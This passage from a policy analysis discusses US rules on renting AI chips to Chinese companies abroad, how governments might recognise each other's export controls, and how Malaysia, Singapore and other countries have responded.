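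BIS also said that some of these rentals had needed a licence since 2023. The October 2023 rule covered exports "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, and most companies had understood this to mean the company that received the chips. In its explanation of the November rule, BIS said the control "is not, and has never been limited only" to exports destined for such companies, and that the phrase also covers a Chinese company that bought the chips indirectly or remotely used more than 50 percent of the data center's computing power.

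This older control therefore has a different test, with no minimum amount of computing power. If a small data center bought 100 H100s to rent 60 of them to a Chinese company, the sale would have needed a licence on BIS's reading, although 60 H100s are far below 12 million TPP. If a large data center bought 10,000 and rented 4,000 to the same company, the sale would have passed the 50 percent test but would now fail the new one.

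BIS has a fair argument based on the word "for". If a Malaysian operator ordered 1,000 chips only because a Chinese developer had agreed to rent them all, it would be natural to say the operator bought them for the developer.

The claim that the rule was always this clear is much less convincing. In 2023 BIS told a commenter who asked about rentals that it was still considering what to do. The phrase "for an entity" does not suggest a 50 percent threshold. BIS's May 2026 guidance on sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad, summarised in Mondaq (2026), would have been an obvious place to mention Chinese tenants of Malaysian-owned data centers, since the question may have affected thousands of chips.

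National Law Review compares BIS's position to discovering that a new toaster had been on the counter all along. Morrison Foerster calls the claims about past rentals "contestable". Steptoe says the claims may raise doubts about the common practice of renting whole servers to Chinese customers.

#### Whether to confess

BIS advised companies to submit a voluntary disclosure if they had violated the older requirement. Disclosure may reduce a company's penalty, but it also gives BIS evidence of conduct that a court might have found lawful. A company that stays silent may have to defend a 2024 sale as late as 2029, because the government has five years to bring a case.

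BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) describes two unrelated cases that show how large the penalties can be. The German company Bosch disclosed that it had shipped about $72 million of goods to Huawei and related companies without the necessary licences, but still agreed to pay a penalty of half that value. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip equipment, paid twice the value of its illegal shipments, the most the law allows. At $30,000 a chip, an illegal sale of 1,000 chips could therefore lead to a penalty of up to $60 million.

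A company that sold chips to a data center with a Chinese tenant could cite BIS's own statements as a good defence. Bosch and Applied Materials dealt with companies on a published blacklist, whereas BIS published the 50 percent test only after the chip sales. The risk is greater for a seller that knew the data center was for one Chinese customer, and greater still if that customer had arranged the purchase.

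### The dispute over the rule

BIS (2026) said in its press release that the rule would stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Though limited, the argument is sound, since a model trained on rented chips is just as capable as one trained on chips its developer owns. Chinese developers were also short of computing power, so renting more would be valuable to them.

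The rule's effect is hard to estimate because nobody has published a reliable count of the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Licence applications may provide the first good figures, at least for rentals above the threshold. BIS could then see whether the rule restricts a large part of China's computing power or only a few companies renting chips in Malaysia.

The same press release says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president, wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. BIS will still decide the licence applications. Under case-by-case review, companies could get quite different results depending on which part of the government prevails.

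Lawyers who advise the industry object mainly to the cost and uncertainty. Holland & Knight expects a significant new burden on chip designers, exporters, data centers and cloud companies. A seller now has to ask a data center about its customers, who may be the seller's competitors and may have contracts that keep their arrangements secret. The data center has to find out whether a customer is training a model for someone else.

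Much of this work is unavoidable if the government wants to control rentals, but BIS could make it easier. It could publish a standard form that lets a data center certify its total rentals to D:5 companies without naming every customer to the seller. The data center would give the details to BIS separately. BIS could also easily clarify whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all customers combined.

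The commercial danger is that data centers in Southeast Asia will buy Huawei chips for their Chinese customers and American chips for everyone else. Chinese customers are also the most likely to have software that runs on Huawei's chips. Splitting purchases this way would weaken the rule without breaking it, though BIS has warned that using Huawei's leading chips may itself violate American law.

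Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that they address the threshold and how BIS adds up linked data centers. Existing providers will need a license 29 days after comments close, so many will have to apply before they know whether BIS will revise the threshold.

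## How far jurisdictions recognise each other's controls

A Chinese developer that uses a Malaysian data centre may soon need approval from both Washington and Beijing, because neither government accepts the other's decisions. Governments can avoid such duplication through mutual recognition, in which they accept each other's controls, licences or audits in place of their own. Some allies already do this for weapons and dual-use goods. Mutual recognition is harder for model weights and rented computing power, partly because few governments have controls on either that others could recognise.

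### The Wassenaar Arrangement

During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their export controls through a committee called COCOM, which restricted trade with the Soviet bloc. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, COCOM's 17 members began negotiating a successor in November 1993, and the parties agreed on the new body, the Wassenaar Arrangement, in December 1995. Russia was a founding member.

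Wassenaar's 42 participating states agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods. Each state then writes the lists into its own law and decides its own licence applications. National lists are therefore similar, but states do not have to recognise each other's licences, so an exporter with a Japanese licence may still need a US one.

The Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls* explains that Wassenaar and the three other main export-control groups rest on informal agreements, not treaties, and decide everything by consensus. A single objection can therefore keep a new item off the list. The process is slow even when nobody objects. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* says that adding a technology can take up to three years and the members hold only one plenary a year.

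Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made agreement much harder. SIPRI reports that the states supporting Ukraine used the groups' control lists to help decide which goods to stop selling to Russia. Any item added to the Wassenaar list could then become another that Russia couldn't buy, which gave Russia a reason to object to additions. The other members cannot easily remove Russia because, according to CSIS, Wassenaar has no procedure for expelling a member, and a proposal to do so would need Russia's own vote.

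Wassenaar also leaves out many of the places that matter most for AI. The membership table in WTO's *International export regulations and controls* does not include China, Taiwan, Malaysia, Singapore, Israel or any Gulf state. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have adopted similar lists, according to CSIS, but Wassenaar's decisions do not bind them.

### Matching national controls

In 2024 a group of like-minded members stopped waiting and introduced national controls. France announced controls on quantum computers and advanced semiconductors in February, Britain updated its list in March and Canada followed in June. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan acted within a few days of each other in September. Norway, which introduced its own controls in October, explained that a control works only if as many countries as possible adopt the same one, because buyers will otherwise go around it.

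The European Union had a particular reason to want a common list, because goods move freely among its members. A machine that needs an export licence in France could be moved to a member without that control and leave the EU from there. In May 2024, EU ministers committed to working on a way to put controls into EU law when Russia had blocked their formal adoption under the Wassenaar Arrangement, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024).

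In September 2025, the European Commission added items including quantum technology, chipmaking equipment and advanced computing circuits to the EU's existing export control list, as WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports.

Two governments can list the same machine and still decide the same licence application differently, so recognition requires each to trust the other's decisions as well as its list. CSIS notes that European governments are wary of any new group that openly targets China, because it could damage their trade with Beijing. An official in Paris might therefore approve a sale to a Chinese university that an official in Washington would refuse.

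### What one government can accept from another

#### Lists of trusted countries

The simplest design is for the exporting government to list countries it trusts and require little or nothing from buyers there. The Diffusion Rule's list of 18 trusted places was one example. BIS has since repealed that rule, but American law still uses such lists. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that AI chips going to several large groups of countries need a licence unless the destination is in Country Group A:5 or A:6, which contain closer partners.

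The exporting government alone decides which countries belong on the list, and it can quickly remove one by amending its own regulation. Its reasons for trusting a country may have little to do with that country's controls. When BIS moved the UAE into A:5 in July 2026, it cited Emirati investment and military help as well as export controls. Holland & Knight report that designers of advanced chips can now qualify as "authorized" only if they are headquartered in A:1, A:5 or Taiwan. On the face of it, an Emirati designer could meet that condition and an Israeli one could not, although Israel has long followed Wassenaar's lists.

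A list of approved countries works fairly well for rented computing power, because data centers in a country removed from the list stop receiving new chips and gradually fall behind. It works badly for model weights, because any copies already in the country stay there. The list also does not distinguish a well-guarded laboratory from a careless start-up in the same city, which is why the Diffusion Rule attached security conditions to each building.

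#### Equivalent controls

A government can instead waive its licence requirement for exports to a partner that has adopted a similar control. The United States did this in September 2024 with a licence exception for "implemented export controls". If Japan controls a type of quantum computer much as the United States does, an American company can ship one to Japan without applying for a licence. CSIS counted 11 countries that had adopted or announced such controls and 24 technologies under the exception, though not every country qualified for every technology.

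BIS decides which countries qualify for which items, and it can withdraw the exception by changing its list. Because it judges each technology separately, a partner can lose the exception for chipmaking tools and keep it for quantum computers. The arrangement also gives other governments a reason to legislate, since their companies then get American goods faster. Its weakness is that BIS can compare two countries' laws much more easily than the quality of their enforcement.

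Under the AUKUS defence partnership, approved companies in Australia, Britain and the United States have been able to exchange many military goods and technical data without individual licences since September 2024. Congress required the State Department to certify first that Australia and Britain had export controls comparable to American ones. Australia tightened its law to qualify, and the department certified both countries in August 2024. The most sensitive items are on a list of excluded technologies and still require ordinary licences.

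The State Department can also end the exemption for a country, an item or a company. This makes AUKUS a better template for controlling weights than a plain country list, since a government could approve each company that holds a copy and exclude the most dangerous models. It is less suitable for rented computing power. The partners check who receives an item, but a data center's risk depends on its customers, who may change every month.

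A more basic obstacle to equivalence, for both model weights and rented computing power, is that one side has no control. The United States no longer controls model weights, so it has no licence requirement from which to exempt a partner. Malaysia does not require a licence to rent out chips, so BIS has no Malaysian control to recognise as equivalent. CSIS warned that Washington might return to unilateral "long-arm" measures if partners failed to match its controls. The November 2026 rule, which threatens penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, fits that description.

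#### Another authority's licence or audit

Accepting another government's individual decisions takes more trust than accepting its laws. EU member states come closest to doing so. A dual-use licence from the exporter's national authority is valid throughout the EU, so a German company can ship through Rotterdam without a Dutch licence. The EU also has general authorisations, which permit many exports in advance. One covers most listed items going to a few close partners, including Japan, Britain and the United States. An exporter registers with its own national authority, and the other member states accept that registration.

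National authorities apply export conditions set by EU law. Before approving a sale, an authority must check whether another member state has refused an essentially identical one, and consult that state if it has. It can still approve the sale, but it must explain why. National authorities can bar an unreliable exporter from using a general authorisation, and the Commission can remove a destination from the authorisation's coverage.

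This system depends on a shared regulation and court, which the United States and Malaysia lack. It would be more realistic for the United States to accept a Malaysian audit. A Malaysian inspector could examine a data center's customer records once and certify the total computing power rented to Chinese companies. BIS could then accept the certificate for all sellers, and withdraw its acceptance if the inspector proved unreliable.

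Royce Tan, an analyst at the Malaysian firm MBSB Research, argues in The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) that Malaysia's first priority should be a secure, confidential way for data centers to report to the authorities, since most have promised their clients secrecy. He also warns that some operators provide only the building and power, while tenants bring the computers. Those operators may not know who ultimately uses the chips, so an inspector would have to question the tenants too.

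An audit could also cover weights, because guards, locks and limits on network connections are much the same whichever government inspects them. Trusting a bad auditor would do much more harm, though, because no later inspection can recover a stolen copy.

#### Certifying a whole jurisdiction

Robert Trager and co-authors proposed a more ambitious system in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), in which an international organisation would set minimum standards for AI and certify countries whose governments enforce them. Participating states would refuse to import goods that depended on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips. The proposal is partly modelled on civil aviation, where an international body audits how well governments supervise their airlines.

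The organisation would assess each country, and any country that failed would lose its certificate and then much of its trade. Small countries could find this fairer than a list that the United States writes alone. The system would work well for rented computing power, because a government can require every data center on its territory to report, including those with no American supplier.

For weights, a certificate would have to depend on the least secure site in a country, not the typical one. The members would also have to agree on how to withdraw certificates. If withdrawal required consensus, a country could block the withdrawal of its own certificate, just as Russia protects itself at Wassenaar. The proposal also leaves out military AI, which is a major target of American export controls.

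### Adding up leaks

The number of partners that a government can safely recognise is different for the two assets. Suppose ten jurisdictions each hold a copy of the same weights, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of a leak in a year. The chance that at least one of them leaks is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 percent

If ten jurisdictions hold copies of a model's weights, and each has an independent 2 percent risk of a leak per year, the chance of at least one leak is about 18 percent in a year and 64 percent over five years. If the tenth jurisdiction's risk is 20 percent instead, the yearly total rises to 33 percent. Halving the risk in the other nine would reduce that total to 27 percent, while halving it only in the tenth would reduce it to 25 percent. Recognition should therefore begin with a minimum security standard for everyone who holds the weights, because good security in nine jurisdictions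 cannot make up for bad security in the tenth.

Leaked computing power adds up across jurisdictions. If ten jurisdictions each have 10,000 H100s and each lets 2 percent of them serve forbidden customers, those customers get 2,000 chips in total. That is a real loss, since DeepSeek used about that many chips to train V3. But the other 98,000 chips remain under control, and ten scattered groups of 200 are much less useful for training than one group of 2,000.

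A government can recognise a partner whose controls on computing power are imperfect, and send it more chips as fewer leak. This approach would make no sense for model weights. A developer's best option is often to keep copies of its weights in a few well-protected places and serve users elsewhere through an API, although foreign customers then depend on a service that another government can turn off.

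These percentages are illustrations, since nobody has published reliable leak rates.

### A Chinese model on American chips in Malaysia

Suppose a Beijing company has not published the weights of its 2.4-trillion-parameter model. It wants to serve customers in Southeast Asia, so it rents 1,000 H100s from a Malaysian-owned data center near Kuala Lumpur. Stored at one byte per parameter, one copy of the model fills the memory of 30 H100s, so the company could run about 33 copies.

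#### What Washington requires

The Remote Access Rule applies because the company renting the chips has its headquarters in China and the 1,000 chips are above the rule's threshold of about 758 H100s. The company only wants to run a finished model, but the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the rule to cover "training or running" advanced models. The rule would apply even if all the model's users were Malaysian.

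The data center needs the licence. If it was already serving the company when BIS published the rule, it must have the licence by 17 February 2027. If it buys more chips, the seller also needs a licence because the destination is Malaysia.

The company could instead rent 750 chips, which would still hold 25 copies of the model. The data center would be below the threshold if it had no other Chinese customers. BIS might still object if those 750 chips were more than half of the data center's capacity, since it claims that selling such chips has required a licence since 2023. Nvidia already requires its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

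#### What Beijing requires

China's draft would restrict the model because of its size. The company would need a licence to run the model abroad once the new catalogue took effect, according to the ministry's answers in IT之家.

Until then, the company only has to consider registration, and it is unclear whether even that is required. None of the triggers that Jincheng Tongda & Neal list clearly fits a company that keeps its model and runs it for itself. If the company used a Malaysian subsidiary, it might have to license the model to that subsidiary, which would bring it closer to having to register.

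#### What Malaysia requires

Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips or make data centers disclose their end users, The Straits Times reports. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export high-performance American AI chips, but chips that stay in the country do not need one.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the planned duty to disclose chips would apply only to chips under US export controls. Malaysian law would thus incorporate the American list, and the duty would change whenever Washington changed the list. A data center with only Huawei chips would have nothing to report. That makes sense if the aim is to stay on good terms with Washington, but it would give Malaysia an incomplete picture of its own computing power.

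#### Where the requirements conflict

The table compares five ways of offering the model in Malaysia, assuming the chips are new H100s and the Chinese catalogue takes effect as drafted.

| Arrangement | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The company rents 1,000 chips from a Malaysian owner | Licence, case by case | Licence; automatic approval uncertain |
| The company buys 1,000 chips for its own data center | Licence, presumption of denial | Automatic licence promised |
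| The company publishes the weights, and a Malaysian firm runs them for its own customers | Licence only because the chips go to Malaysia | Automatic licence for publication |
| The Malaysian firm uses weights published before the catalogue | The same | No licence |
| The company serves Malaysian users from China | No licence for chips in Malaysia | No licence for online use |

The two governments prefer opposite arrangements because each wants someone it can supervise to be in charge. The Chinese ministry considers a model safer in a data center that a Chinese company owns and controls, so it offers an automatic licence. BIS considers that arrangement the worst case and applies a presumption of denial. If a Malaysian company owns the data center, BIS is more willing to approve, but the Chinese company loses its clearest claim to the automatic licence.

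The company and its landlord can still obey both laws if both governments grant licences, but supplying the information needed for a licence could be a bigger obstacle. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official permission. If BIS asked for ownership or training records stored in Beijing, and Chinese officials thought the law applied, the data centre might be unable to complete its application.

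The Malaysian firm in the third row could run the same model on the same chips far more easily if it were not working for the Chinese company. The American rule restricts who controls the computing power, not which model it runs. That is reasonable if the worry is Chinese companies using the chips for something else, but it does not limit the spread of the model.

### Malaysia's change of position

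Malaysia moved quickly towards enforcing American decisions in November 2026. The United States was investigating Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, over claims that it had diverted Nvidia chips to China, which the company denies. On 10 November, Johari said that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary was not under investigation, because Malaysia had no credible evidence and no formal request from abroad. Eight days later, CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reported that Malaysia was investigating the subsidiary.

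On 24 November BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List. Malaysia then had data centers told not to host the seven, lease space to them or provide them with services, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). These restrictions go further than the American listing, which mainly restricts what people may supply to the companies. Malaysia adopted the list even though it said that only two of the three companies listed as Malaysian were Malaysian.

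Malaysia follows American lists, but BIS has not accepted any Malaysian check in return. In Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions*, Johari said the United States should tell Malaysia which companies intend to bring in chips so that Malaysia can monitor them. He also said he had not seen documents showing that any data-center tenant had re-exported chips.

Much of the reason is economic. Data centers and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. CIMB Bank estimates that the American rule could lower Malaysia's growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Losing access to American chips altogether would presumably lower growth much more.

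The industry estimates that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-center capacity serves the Chinese market. This is the closest available measure of the size of the business, but it covers electrical capacity rather than AI chips and includes ordinary cloud services such as shopping and social media. The trade ministry had no customer details of its own in late November, so it could not confirm the estimate.

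### Other governments' positions

Singapore's government told parliament in February 2025 that it had no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it expected companies to take them into account. That month prosecutors charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to suppliers about where servers would end up. Singapore can use fraud law to punish false statements about American chips without adopting the American control.

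Singapore's authorities also complained in November 2026 that they had "received limited information or assistance" from the United States in their 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies. BIS says it will judge licence applications for Singapore partly by how well the country's government cooperates with it on enforcement. If Singapore's account is right, BIS may treat those applications less favourably because of poor cooperation for which the United States was partly responsible.

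Japan and Britain receive more recognition. Both were on the Diffusion Rule's trusted list and adopted matching controls in 2024, and Britain also has the AUKUS exemption. In April 2024 Japan's trade ministry suggested cooperating on export controls with countries outside Wassenaar, including Singapore and Malaysia. Such cooperation could eventually give BIS an Asian partner's assessment of Malaysian enforcement, but it does not remove the need for an American licence.

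Whether a country's controls are recognised depends heavily on how each scheme is designed, as South Korea's case shows. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists South Korea among 18 trusted places. But it was not among the eleven countries that CSIS counted as having matching controls, which were nine European states, Japan and Australia. The United States was thus ready in January 2025 to let Korean companies buy unlimited AI chips, while Korea was not yet in the group that could receive certain quantum and chipmaking technology under the exception.

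The EU now has a common control on advanced computing circuits, but its law still does not seem to cover renting out their computing power. A European data center with a large Chinese customer would therefore deal mainly with the US government, as a Malaysian one does.

The Gulf states have gained better terms than Malaysia by negotiating. A&O Shearman reports that BIS presumes it will approve applications for the UAE and for countries in Country Group D:4, which includes Saudi Arabia, but reviews Malaysian applications case by case. BIS may have good evidence that more chips leak from Malaysia, but the Gulf states also offered investment and military cooperation, and the published rules do not show how much each factor counted.

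#### Pax Silica

The United States launched the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025. Its first signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia, and Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026. The signatories promised to cooperate on secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres, and to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. These commitments might seem a natural basis for recognising each other's controls.

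The declaration is not binding and does not oblige members to accept each other's licences. Singapore had been a member for almost a year when BIS named it as a country with an unacceptable risk of diversion, so signing had not made the United States trust its controls. The group could still become useful if its members agreed on a common standard for checking data-center customers, since several of them host large data centers or supply equipment for them.

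#### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China are much further from recognising each other's controls, because each wants to limit what the other's companies can obtain. But after President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the two governments announced an AI dialogue, and the American side also described a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported that month. They planned to hold their next exchange by November.

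In October China's Commerce Ministry said it wanted to work with other countries, on equal terms, against the uncontrolled spread of AI technology. American officials similarly worry about criminals and terrorists getting it. This is one practical subject on which the two governments could cooperate without trusting each other's licences. If someone stole the weights of a dangerous model, the government that found out first could warn the other, and both could look for copies before they spread.
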